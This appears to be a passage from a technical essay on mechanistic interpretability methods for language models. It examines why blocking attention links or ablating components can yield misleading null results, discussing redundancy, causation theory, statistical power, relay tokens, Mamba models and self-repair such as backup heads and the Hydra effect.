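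Mueller argues that missing a few components can matter even when there are many to test, because the misses may not be random. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, removing one component at a time will systematically hide the more redundant kinds. I think this is the right concern for anyone who compares null results across tasks.

### Is a redundant route a cause?

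Under what philosophers call the but-for test, a factor is a cause only if changing it would have prevented the outcome. By this test, a route didn't help to produce an output that would have been the same without it. Kumaran and colleagues reason this way about their ablations when they conclude that a position isn't necessary for reporting confidence if ablating it has no effect. This is the right standard for someone who wants to delete a connection or predict what a particular intervention will do.

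The other answer is that a cause is whatever contributed to the outcome. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, defends this view with the example of a poisoning. Jane and Julie each give Bob a lethal dose, and he dies. Neither dose was necessary for his death, but hardly anyone would say that neither woman caused it.

Joseph Halpern handles this case with a definition of causation that refines his earlier work with Judea Pearl. He looks for a minimal set of factors that, if changed together while some others kept their actual values, would have prevented the outcome. Every member of such a set counts as part of the cause. Jane and Julie form such a set, and so do the two routes in the capped example. The definition therefore gives a reason to block links jointly.

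It has a problem when Jane gives half a lethal dose and Julie gives a whole one. Taking away Julie's dose is enough to save Bob, so the minimal set contains only Julie, and Jane doesn't count as a cause. But if Julie's only alternative had been to give half a dose, saving Bob would also have required Jane to give less, so Jane would count as a cause. Dyrkolbotn objects that Jane's status shouldn't depend on what Julie might have done instead. He proposes that we treat a possible cause as preempted only when there is independent evidence of preemption.

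The result also depends on what researchers put in place of a removed signal. Suppose one route carries 1, another carries 0.5, and the model answers correctly if the total is at least 1. Blocking the stronger route leaves only 0.5, so the model answers incorrectly. Replacing that route's signal with an average that still carries 0.5 brings the total to 1, so the model still answers correctly and the route appears unnecessary.

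The contribution view also has a problem: practically every link contributes something, because the softmax never gives an unblocked link a weight of exactly zero. The claim that a link contributed is only interesting if the contribution is large enough to matter when other routes are closed, which joint blocking and restoring can test. Still, "the information isn't routed here" is naturally read as a claim about what happened in the untouched run. A single block can't establish that claim, because it tests whether the link is necessary, not whether the model used it.

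### How large an effect the sample excludes

Even without any redundancy, "no different from the control" is only as strong as the sample behind it. Kumaran and colleagues used 500 trials in their short prompt and found that blocking the final token from the question and answer changed about 10% of the stated confidences, roughly as many as in the control. If we treat the two conditions as independent samples of 500, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends this far on either side:

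$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{500} + \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{500}} \approx 0.037$$

If the observed rates are equal, the data are compatible with a true difference of up to about 3.7 percentage points in either direction. Blocking the final token from attending to the newline after the answer changed about 21% of the responses at the peak of the effect, about 11 points more than the control. The null result rules out an effect that large, but an effect a third of that size could still exist.

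Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect that exists. If the true rates were 10% and 13%, an experiment with 500 trials per condition would find a significant difference only about a third of the time. Finding it four times out of five would take about 1,800 trials per condition.

Comparing the two blocks question by question can narrow the interval. If each block changes the answers to 50 of the same 500 questions, and 40 of those 50 are the same for both blocks, the interval shrinks to about ±1.8 points. If the two sets of 50 don't overlap, it is about ±3.9 points, so this comparison doesn't help.

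Small samples are a particular problem when researchers keep only the prompts a model answers correctly. Yamakoshi and colleagues focused on the largest ALBERT partly because a BERT model got only 22 of their 200 sentence pairs right by a strict standard. If an intervention changed none of 22 answers, the true change rate could still be as high as 13%.

An ordinary significance test can't establish that two conditions are the same, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real difference. In equivalence testing, the researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and then tries to reject the hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large. The usual procedure runs one test for each direction. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

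With 500 trials per condition and equal observed rates of 10%, that interval is about ±3.1 points. The experiment could therefore establish equivalence within 5 points, but not within 3. To have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 2 points, a researcher would need about 3,900 trials per condition, even if the true difference were zero. The choice of margin must not depend on the result. A sensible choice is a fixed fraction of the effect of a link known to matter, such as a fifth of the 11 points above.

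### Bounding what a search has missed

Equivalence testing covers one link at a time, but researchers often want to know whether a search over a whole network has missed anything important. They can rarely test every component. On a 1,024-token prompt, Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations, and patching each one takes a separate run.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, study attribution patching, a shortcut that estimates the effect of replacing an activation. It multiplies the change in the activation by the gradient, the rate at which the score responds to small changes in that activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component. But the estimate can be far too small when attention is saturated, because a small change then has almost no effect even though a large one may have a big effect. It can also fail when a component's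 direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, because a small error in either one is then large relative to the total. Their improved method, AtP\*, recalculates the attention weights and repeats the gradient calculation with one layer at a time left out.

To find out what AtP\* has missed, they set aside the components it ranks highly and patch random subsets of the rest. If AtP\* had missed a component with a large effect, the subsets that contain it should tend to give different results from those that don't. The results therefore put a statistical bound on the size of any missed effect.

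This bound doesn't cover redundancy, because Kramár and colleagues define a component's true effect as the effect of replacing it alone. In the capped example, each route's true effect is therefore zero, so missing both routes doesn't count as an error.

Blocking random subsets could still help find redundant links. Suppose 20 links are each harmless to block individually, but two of them carry the same essential information. Testing every pair takes 190 experiments. If we instead include each link in a block with probability one half, a block contains both redundant links a quarter of the time, and the probability that 20 such blocks all miss the pair is 0.3%. However, each block covers about ten links and needs a control of similar size.

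## Information that moved earlier or through other tokens

If we block by→Music in layers 20 to 30 of GPT-2, the product's identity can still reach "by" in other ways. "By" can attend to "Music" outside this layer window, such as in layer 15 or layer 35. Or "owned" can attend to "Music", and "by" can then attend to "owned", which makes "owned" a relay token. Widening the window to all 48 layers blocks the first route but not the second.

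Earlier-layer leakage happens when the information moves to another position, either the reader or a relay, in layers before the blocked ones. It is easy to miss because the residual stream at that position keeps the information, so the block starts too late to have an effect.

### Counting the open routes

Take a model with 62 layers and a block that covers 12 of them. The reader can still read the source directly in the other 50. If the block covers all 62, the information has to go through a relay, which must read the source in one layer before the reader reads the relay in a later one. The number of ways to choose those two layers is

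$$\frac{62 \times 61}{2} = 1{,}891$$

Each relay therefore adds 1,891 two-step routes, and 100 tokens between the source and the reader add 189,100. Routes through two relays in a row need three layers, which makes 37,820 routes for each pair of relays and about 187 million for all the pairs among 100 tokens. (In a model without a causal mask, such as Laya, tokens before the source can be relays too.)

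These routes are possible, but the model may not use them. Heads give most tokens very little weight, and much of what a relay picks up is useless for the output, so the count doesn't measure how likely it is that something leaked. But there are too many routes to rule out leakage by closing them one at a time.

### When the reader already has the information

The experiments on Laya showed that a reader can get much of what it needs from layers outside the window. Older evidence shows how early a model can finish reading. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) asked three 32-layer models (Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B) for the capitals of 194 countries. At a chosen layer, they replaced the vectors at all positions before the last with random ones, so that the last position had nothing useful left to read. The models answered as well as before if they did this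 in roughly the last 30% of the layers, but accuracy was close to chance if they did it too early.

In another experiment, they replaced the vector for "Italy" with the one for "France" from a different prompt. Swapping the vector at layers up to a certain depth made the models answer "Paris". When the swap came in the top third of the network, the models still answered "Rome". If we blocked the last position from reading "Italy" in layers 25 to 30 of one of these models, we would therefore expect a null result, even though the answer depends entirely on the country.

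Comparing the two experiments also gives a rough test for relays. The swap changes only the country's name, whereas the random vectors also wipe out any relay tokens. If information about the country had stayed in relay tokens for many layers before reaching the last position, the swap would have stopped working long before the random vectors became harmless. But both changes happen at about the same depth, around layers 20 to 25, so there is no sign that relays held the information for many layers. The figures are too coarse to rule out a shorter relay.

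The depth at which a model stops reading from earlier tokens varies with the task. Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics, solved sums such as "1+2+3=" normally only if the random vectors were confined to about the last 10% of its layers. On questions about a paragraph of text, Llama-2 tolerated random vectors after layers 25 to 27. Mistral lost accuracy even when Ben-Artzy and Schwartz only froze the earlier tokens' vectors, unless they did so in the last two or three layers. These models are all old and small, so the exact depths probably don't carry over to current ones. But before interpreting a null result from a late window, researchers should still show that some other link matters at that depth on the same task.

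### Relays between an image and an answer

Models that process images and text are useful for testing relays, because a prompt can place hundreds of image tokens between a question and its answer. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B, which answers worse when the question comes before the image than when it comes after. On 250 yes/no questions, they blocked the last position from attending to the question, the image or a random stretch of text of the same length, in all 36 text layers.

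With the question after the image, accuracy was 58.8%. Blocking the question lowered it by 5.6 points, and blocking the image did not change it. With the question before the image, accuracy was 57.6%. Blocking the question had no significant effect (+0.4 points), while blocking the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. The random blocks changed accuracy by at most 0.8 points. The researchers conclude that the model computes its answer from whichever comes second, the question or the image.

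In an appendix, they explain that the block removes only the direct link between the question and the answer. Tokens in between, such as punctuation and the instruction to answer yes or no, can still attend to the question and pass its content on. They use this to explain why accuracy fell only partly, but these indirect routes matter at least as much for the two null results.

When the question comes last, the null result for the image can't mean that the model didn't need the image. In this order, Qwen3-VL answers 79% of the image-question pairs in the full NaturalBench benchmark correctly, which it could hardly do from the questions alone. The question's tokens come after the image and can read it, so they are the obvious relays. (In the sample of 250, accuracy was only about nine points above a coin flip, so there wasn't much to lose.)

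When the question comes first, the image tokens can relay information from it to later tokens. An image takes up about 2,300 tokens in this model, and each one adds 630 two-step routes across 36 layers, for a total of about 1.45 million. The question does change the image tokens' vectors. Abhinandan and colleagues gave the model one picture with two different questions and compared these vectors in the last layer. Their average cosine similarity was 0.825, compared with exactly 1 when the picture came first and the causal mask hid the question from it. But only about 5% of the change that a question caused was specific to that question, and the rest reflected the presence of any question.

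So the image tokens could pass on part of the question, but we don't know whether the answer relied on it. There is other evidence that the model makes poor use of a question placed first, since repeating the question after the image raised the share of groups with all four answers correct from 27.0% to 35.0%, about the same as when the question appeared only at the end. This makes the researchers' interpretation plausible, though the null result alone doesn't establish it. Also blocking attention from the image tokens to the question would test it more directly.

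Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) come closer to that test in *Back to the Question*. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, questions that were each about one image, and added five irrelevant images to each question. They collected 2,323 questions that the model got right without these distractors and wrong with them. Here a successful block repairs the answer by keeping out information that misleads the model. The table gives the share of these failures that each block repaired.

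| Tokens that can't read the distractors | Layers 0–8 | Layers 9–17 | Layers 18–27 | All 28 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last position only | 3% | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| All text after the images | 19% | 47% | 7% | 57% |
| Every other token | 34% | 56% | 7% | 76% |

The second row shows that the distractors do affect the answer. Their misleading information travels through the question and the other text after the images, mostly in layers 9 to 17. A researcher who tried only the first row would conclude that the distractors hardly matter, and blocking that link in every layer would seem to confirm it. The attention weights fit the indirect route, since the last position puts little weight on any image and its attention to the question peaks at 46% in layer 14.

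Even with all the text blocked, information can still move through other tokens. Blocking all other tokens as well, which mainly adds the relevant image, repairs another 19% of the failures when the block covers all layers. Some of the interference presumably reaches the relevant image's tokens first and the text only afterwards. Blocking only a window of layers can also miss part of the effect. In the table, blocking all other tokens repairs 56% of the failures when applied to the middle nine layers and 76% when applied to all 28.

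With that last block, no content from the distractors can reach the answer, so the remaining 24% of failures must have another cause. The distractors still lengthen the prompt and shift the positions of other tokens. When Huynh and colleagues used black images as distractors, this model's accuracy fell by 2.4 points on average, compared with 13.1 for real images. We should therefore compare other blocks with a repair rate of 76%, not 100%. Blocking all the text in every layer achieves three quarters of that 76%, and blocking only the last position achieves about 4% of it.

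### Relays that compute, and information from absence

A relay token can pass on a result computed from the tokens it reads, rather than a copy of them. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer model with one attention head per layer to count letters. Given a string such as "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should output 8, the number of times "v" occurs before the bar. In the first layer, the "v" after the bar attends to the earlier occurrences and obtains the count. In the second layer, the colon reads the count from that "v".

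To check this, they patched in activations from a string that differed by one letter. Patching the head's output at the "v" after the bar accounted for nearly all of the effect on the answer, and then patching the colon's second-layer output added almost nothing. Blocking the colon from reading any letter before the bar, in both layers, should therefore change little, even though the answer is a count of those letters.

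The information also changes form as it moves between tokens. To find out what a vector contains, Huang and colleagues train a second model to generate inputs that produce nearly the same vector. The inputs generated for the vector at the "v" after the bar have the same letter and count as the original, while those generated for the head's output at the colon have the same count but often a different letter. Anyone who searched the colon's vector for "v" might therefore wrongly conclude that no information had arrived from that token.

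Models can rely more on relays when inputs are harder. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer model to find the path from the root of a 16-node tree to a chosen leaf. The prompt lists the tree's connections in pairs, and the model gets 99.7% of the paths right. At the last position, the model starts from the goal and climbs one level of the tree per layer, up to five levels. For longer paths, it also uses what the researchers call register tokens, which are commas or tokens whose content other positions have already copied. The model works out other pieces of the path at these tokens in parallel, then joins the pieces at the last position.

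Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the register tokens' vectors after layer 4 with vectors from another tree. This had no effect on paths of up to four steps, very little at five, and a significant effect on longer ones. A test set of only short paths would have produced a null result, even though the model relies on these tokens for longer ones. If the set had included only a few long paths, averaging would have hidden most of the effect. To find out which register tokens mattered in particular examples, the researchers blocked the last position from attending to them in the final two layers, rather than in just one, to limit leakage.

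The absence of a token can also convey information to a later position. Suppose a head gives the word "not" a weight of 0.9 when it is present, and otherwise puts nearly all its weight on the first token of the prompt. The head's output then differs between "The shop is open" and "The shop is not open". In the affirmative sentence, the output indicates that there is no negation, but this information doesn't come through attention to "shop", "is" or "open", so blocking attention to those words one at a time would not locate it.

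In the negative sentence, blocking the link to "not" sends the head's attention back to the first token. The head then produces roughly the output it normally produces for an affirmative sentence. Besides withholding information, the block therefore gives the rest of the network a false signal, and the model may answer confidently that the shop is open.

### Mamba and hybrid models

All these counts assume that only attention moves information between positions. In Mamba, each layer instead keeps a running state that it updates at every token:

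$$h_i = \lambda_i h_{i-1} + B_i c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the input at position $i$, $\lambda_i$ determines how much of the old state survives, and $B_i$ determines what the layer adds. The layer then computes its output at position $i$ from $h_i$. Information from "Music" reaches "by" only after passing through the updates at "is", "owned" and "by", and it is mixed with information from every other token in the state. There is no single by→Music weight that we could set to zero.

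We can still calculate what position $j$ contributed to the state at position $i$, which is $\lambda_i \lambda_{i-1} \cdots \lambda_{j+1} B_j c_j$, and subtract it for one reader. This is the nearest equivalent of a block, but it is less complete. Before each update, Mamba mixes every token with the few tokens just before it and applies a nonlinear function, so the input at "is" already contains some information from "Music", which remains after we subtract the contribution of "Music" itself. Subtraction also leaves the other contributions unchanged, whereas a softmax would increase them. That removes one source of error, but it means that we can't directly compare effect sizes in Mamba and transformers.

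Mamba has no attention, but information moves between its token positions much as it does in a transformer. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, patched vectors from a clean run into a corrupted one for 400 facts in a 64-layer Mamba model. Up to about layer 46, restoring the vector at the end of the subject's name helped recover the answer. In later layers, restoring it there had almost no effect, while restoring the vector at the last position recovered the answer completely, so the fact had moved between positions without attention. They found that many methods developed for transformers also work on Mamba, but that a form of attention patching doesn't transfer as easily.

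Hybrid models combine attention layers with layers like Mamba's. If a hybrid has 48 layers and only six use attention, blocking a link in all six still leaves 42 layers through which the source can influence the reader without any relay. A drop in performance is as informative as in a transformer, but we can conclude much less from a null result, because the other layers may have carried all the necessary information. We would need a second kind of intervention to block those routes too, and each intervention would need its own control.

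### Closing the routes, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to block the link in every layer. This closes all the direct routes, but we can no longer tell where in the network the transfer happens, and it disturbs the model more than blocking a narrow window of layers does. It can also miss nearly all of the transfer if the information passes through other tokens, as the distractor experiment shows.

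Blocking every later token from reading the source also closes the relay routes, because each starts with a later token reading the source. The block must cover every layer. In the 62-layer model, blocking all later tokens only in layers 25 to 36 closes 378 of the 1,891 two-step routes per relay. Later tokens must also be blocked from reading any earlier tokens that hold the same information. If "owned" can't read "Music" but can still read "Beats", it may work out the product anyway. If the output survives a block that meets both conditions, the model either didn't need the source or compensated through self-repair.

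However, a block this broad removes the source for every purpose, including ones unrelated to the question. If performance drops, we learn that something needed the source but not which route mattered, so the block locates little more than mean ablation at the source would. Cutting off tokens the model doesn't need does limited harm. In the distractor experiment, blocking all other tokens from attending to the distractors in layers 9 to 17 spoiled only 5% of the answers that had been right. The risk is greater when the model needs the blocked tokens. When Abhinandan and colleagues put the question first and extended their image block to the tokens after it, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 37.2%. Missing information alone should leave a model guessing at around 50%, so the block must have done something else too. They treat this result only as supporting evidence.

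Researchers can instead block every route except one and see whether the output survives. Geva and colleagues did this with direct links when they let the last position read only one token of the subject. To test for relays, we would leave the reader's direct link open and block all the other later tokens from reading the source. If the output survives, the direct link is enough. Comparing this run with one that blocks only the direct link and one that blocks every route also reveals redundancy. Huynh and colleagues didn't run a test that blocks the text tokens but spares the last position, so we know that the distractors can mislead the model without the direct link, but not whether they could mislead it through the direct link alone.

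If the output isn't preserved, the result of this design is hard to interpret, because a network with so many blocked links is far from its normal state. If the output is preserved, we learn what the open route can carry, which may be more than it carries in an untouched run. The design also takes many runs, since testing 100 possible relays one at a time requires 100 separate blocks and at least as many controls.

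The last remedy is to shorten the prompt. If the reader comes directly after the source and the model has a causal mask, there are no relays between them, and blocking the link from source to reader in every layer closes every route. But a model may handle the shorter prompt differently. Moving the question from one side of the image to the other changed which block hurt Qwen3-VL's performance, even with the same content. Removing tokens that look empty can also remove positions the model uses for computation, as the register tokens show. Some tokens also have to stay, such as the fixed template tokens that mark turns in the prompts for stated confidence. Even five of them leave 9,455 two-step routes in a 62-layer model, so the block still has to cover the relays in a short prompt.

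## Components that compensate for what is removed

An output can also persist after a block because later parts of the network behave differently without the blocked signal. Researchers call this self-repair. Nearly all the evidence for it comes from experiments that remove attention heads or whole layers rather than single links, and it isn't settled how much of the effect is really repair.

### Three reasons an output can survive

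Suppose component A raises the score for "Apple", component B sits in a later layer, and removing A leaves the score unchanged. B may be a parallel route that was supplying the same information all along. It may be a backup that starts contributing only after A is gone, which philosophers call preemption. Or it may be a counterweight that lowers the score in response to A and stops doing so once A is gone.

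In the table below, A always contributes 1. With a parallel route, the score can't go above 1. With a counterweight, the rest of the network contributes another 1.

| | Parallel route | Backup | Counterweight |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's contribution while A is intact | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B's contribution after A's removal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score of the untouched network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score without A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
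| Score without B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Score without A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Removing A alone can't show whether B is a backup, a parallel route or a counterweight. Removing B raises the score only if B is a counterweight, and that is also the only case in which removing both components does no harm. A backup and a parallel route differ only in what B does in the intact network.

With a counterweight, as with the cancelling signals Mueller describes, the null result is accurate about the net effect, but it would be wrong to conclude that A carried no information about Apple.

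### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Kevin Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads in 2022, when they worked out how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John. Attention heads that they called name movers copy "Mary" to the last position. When the researchers replaced the output of these heads with its average, other heads in later layers, which they called backup name movers, took over part of the copying. A few negative name movers, which normally make the correct name less likely, also had a weaker effect, which appeared to offset some of the loss.

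Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so might train the remaining parts to compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, which rules dropout out as a general explanation.

Researchers ran 1,209 factual prompts through a 32-layer model and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what a layer's output adds to the logit of the top-ranked token while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output at the last position and let all later layers recompute. They took the replacements from 15 other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. We would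 expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer may also damage the later layers that rely on it.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues measured every layer's direct effect again after each removal. In their example prompts, removing layer 18's attention output substantially increased the direct effect of layer 20's attention output, while other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that regrows its severed heads. Late MLPs, which lowered the logit of the top-ranked token in the untouched model, lowered it less after the removal.

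At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance in how later layers changed. But nearly all of the response at that layer came from MLPs suppressing less, so the most predictable case of the Hydra effect hardly involves a new head.

If other components restore 70% of what blocking removes, the remaining effect is 0.3 of its original size and can easily appear to be null. With the same noise, a researcher needs about $1/0.3^2 \approx 11$ times as many trials to detect it.

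### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole attention layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of language. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore removed one head at a time, in models of several families and sizes, while the models processed ordinary text. In Pythia-1B, for example, they used a million tokens of its training data. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect:

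$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in later layers, on the tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. The repair was usually partial and varied a great deal from token to token. Removing a head sometimes even raised the correct token's logit. One head in Pythia-410M had a large direct effect on many tokens, but that effect had no clear relation to the result of removing the head.

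One of the two mechanisms they identified involves no change in any component. Before a model converts its final vector into logits, a normalisation step (LayerNorm or a close relative) divides the vector by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains gets larger. For a head in the last layer, with no other components after it, the change is

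$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in the divisor therefore offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for possibly 30% of the self-repair they measured.

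How often normalisation amplifies the remaining signals depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, it did so on 91% of the relevant tokens when the replacement came from other text, on 99% when it was an average, and on all of them when it was zero. This amplification can mask a loss measured in logits. But normalisation scales all the logits by about the same factor, so it barely affects their ranking and can't restore a top-ranked token that the removal has displaced. It therefore has almost no effect on the change rate.

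The second mechanism is a small set of neurons in late MLPs that counteract the output of earlier components, and do so less when researchers remove the head. Different neurons are involved on different prompts. Given all this variation, Rushing and Nanda thought it unlikely that self-repair has a single explanation.

### The case for standing opposition

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the components that seem to compensate after an ablation were responding to the removed component all along, and that the ablation only reveals this. A single removal can't test the claim, because it compares only two states, with the component and without it. To distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion to the change, researchers have to weaken the signal in steps.

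They gave four instruction-tuned models (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) statements to judge as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the verdict. They then set the core neuron's activation to a chosen value $v$ and expressed that value as a dose:

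$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the statement and on its partner, and $\Delta$ is the partner's activation minus the statement's own. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the partner's activation. At each dose, they measured how much each later component contributed to the correct verdict. A component that switches on would contribute a constant amount until the core's signal was nearly gone, and then rise. A standing response should instead give a straight line:

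$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma$ measures how the component's contribution changes with the core's, and the constant "own" is the component's contribution when the core favours neither verdict. A negative slope means that the component shifts towards one verdict as the core shifts towards the other.

On true statements, for example, one late neuron in Gemma lowered the score for the correct verdict by 1.42 in the untouched model but raised it by 0.47 at a dose of −1. At that dose the core pushed towards "false", so the neuron supported "true" by opposing it.

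Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Slopes tended to be steeper for components whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output weights (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). Because this alignment can be computed without running the model, the correlation suggests that training builds the connection into the network.

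They then went back to GPT-2 small and the sentences about Mary and John, and changed the output of two name movers in steps. Seven of the ten heads they could test in later layers responded linearly, all with negative slopes. Five of the seven were backup name movers, with slopes from −0.13 to −0.02. A negative name mover had the steepest slope, −0.89, nearly three times the combined slopes of the five backups. Much of the compensation in the best-known example of backup heads may therefore come from a head that stops suppressing the name.

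### How far that evidence reaches

The results make it unlikely that all self-repair consists of inactive components becoming active. They are also consistent with the late MLPs in Chinchilla and the neurons that Rushing and Nanda found. But the argument from these results to a single explanation has several weak steps.

Ahmad and colleagues call any component with a negative slope a counterweight, even if it opposes nothing in the untouched model. For example, a component whose own contribution is 0.1 and whose slope is −0.1 contributes 0 at a dose of 1 and 0.1 at a dose of 0. By the definitions in the table above, this is a backup that comes on gradually. Several Llama components had contributions that round to zero in the untouched model. The straight lines are evidence about how compensation grows, but they don't show that every compensating component already had an opposing effect in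 the untouched model.

Another problem is that each point on a line is the mean over several hundred pairs of prompts, so the average would rise smoothly even if a backup switched on abruptly at a different dose for each prompt. A quadratic curve also predicted the averages at intermediate doses with about a sixth of the squared error of a straight line, although Ahmad and colleagues point out that the curvature is small.

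The choice of components also limits the conclusion. In the four larger models, they tested only components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, at one position in one kind of prompt. They acknowledge that their results don't rule out a true backup, which would have almost no connection to the core until the core is removed. The size of the effect varies widely. At a dose of −1, the Gemma neuron restored 17% of the lost score on true statements and 25% on false ones. Blocking the contribution of its counterpart in Llama lowered that model's remaining score on true statements by only 1.7%.

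They also claim that the usual ablation methods give each prompt a different and often extreme dose. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Replacing the activation with zero gives the true statement a dose of −2, well beyond the partner's activation. Replacing it with an average usually gives a dose near 0, but not for every pair. In GPT-2 small, replacing the output of one name mover with an average put 40% of the pairs outside the range from −1 to 1, compared with 8% for another name mover.

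In mean ablation, a large dose doesn't necessarily produce an unusual activation. If a neuron's activation is 2.05 on a true statement and 1.95 on its partner, and its average over the dataset is 2.2, mean ablation is a dose of 4. The dose is large because the neuron's activations on the two statements barely differ, but 2.2 may be an ordinary value for it. The claim that ablations push components outside their normal range is therefore much more convincing for zero ablation than for mean ablation.

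Ahmad and colleagues infer from their own dosing experiments that the noise Rushing and Nanda reported arises because each replacement delivers a different dose. This is plausible, but it still needs testing on ordinary text, where the noise appeared and which doesn't come in true and false pairs. They also found that normalisation accounts for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, but they caution that this check doesn't carry over to deletions, which they didn't perform.

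### Holding later components still

Researchers can also prevent compensation and measure the effect without it. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) does this with witness pinning, adapted from Halpern's work on causation. In the story of the bottle, we would hold fixed that Billy's rock never hits. The bottle then survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw counts as a cause. In a network, the researcher pins later components, called witnesses, to their original values.

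Let $a$ be the original prompt, $a'$ an alternative prompt, $M$ the components under test and $W$ the witnesses. $Y$ is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. The effect of $M$ is then

$$Y(a, M(a), W(a)) - Y(a, M(a'), W(a))$$

The first term is the model's unmodified output on the original prompt. In the second, the components under test take their values from the alternative prompt, the witnesses keep their values from the original prompt, and all other components recompute as usual. Researchers rarely know which components will compensate, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average the effect over many random choices of witnesses.

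In GPT-2 small, the primary name movers scored 0.14 without witnesses and the backups scored 0.74, so an ordinary search would rank the backups as more important. With witnesses, the primaries scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

The score of 0.74 is odd if the backups are dormant in the untouched model, because replacing the output of an idle component should change little. At least some of them were presumably already contributing, which would make them partly a parallel route. The score of 1.16 may overstate how important the primaries are in the untouched model. If the witnesses include the negative name mover with the steep slope, pinning makes it keep suppressing a name that the primaries no longer promote. In the untouched model, that suppression offsets part of the primaries' contribution.

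The alternative to pinning is joint ablation, which removes the component and its suspected compensators together. Applying both methods to the earlier example, where the untouched score is 1, shows that they measure different things.

| | Parallel route | Backup | Counterweight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score without A, with B pinned | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Pinning B misses a parallel route because B goes on supplying the information, but joint ablation finds it. If B is a counterweight, joint ablation shows that the pair adds nothing, while pinning shows what A contributes before B offsets it. Both methods reveal a backup. Using both methods therefore distinguishes all three cases, provided the researcher has identified the right B.

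Finding the right B is the hard part. Vaidyanathan and colleagues built a search method that replaces the outputs of large random sets of heads, then works with smaller and smaller sets. They tested it on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In all three models, starting with large sets improved their estimates of how well the method finds the important heads, compared with training on one head at a time. Pinning every eligible witness gave lower scores in GPT-2 and Llama. In Qwen3 it found heads that were more specific to the task but did worse on the other two measures. Most of these differences are smaller than their estimated uncertainty, so they are only a weak reason to prefer joint ablation.

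Pinning can also create a null result. Suppose an MLP in layer 35 normally turns the signal from A into a higher score for "Apple". If we pin that MLP, it keeps raising the score even after A is removed. Pinning everything after A leaves only A's direct effect, as McGrath and colleagues define it, so it misses A's effects through other components. Researchers should pin the components they suspect of compensating, but not those that pass the signal on.

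### What carries over to blocked links

None of these experiments blocked an attention link. Wang and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda removed the output of heads, McGrath and colleagues removed the output of whole layers, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the output of heads with values from another prompt. Ahmad and colleagues adjusted single neurons, heads and directions in the weights. How far their results apply to blocking depends on the kind of compensation.

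Counterweights probably carry over best from removing heads to blocking attention. If blocking attention from "by" to "Music" changes the vector at "by" in the same way as removing a head would, a late MLP at that position responds in the same way. Widening the block doesn't prevent this, because an MLP takes input only from its own position. A measured effect may therefore be small partly because neurons in that MLP have less to oppose.

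Normalisation also affects blocked runs, but perhaps less. A block only shifts a head's attention to other tokens, so the head's output may keep roughly its usual size. That would make a block more like replacing the output with one from other text than replacing it with zero. Researchers can check this by comparing the length of the final vector in the blocked and unblocked runs.

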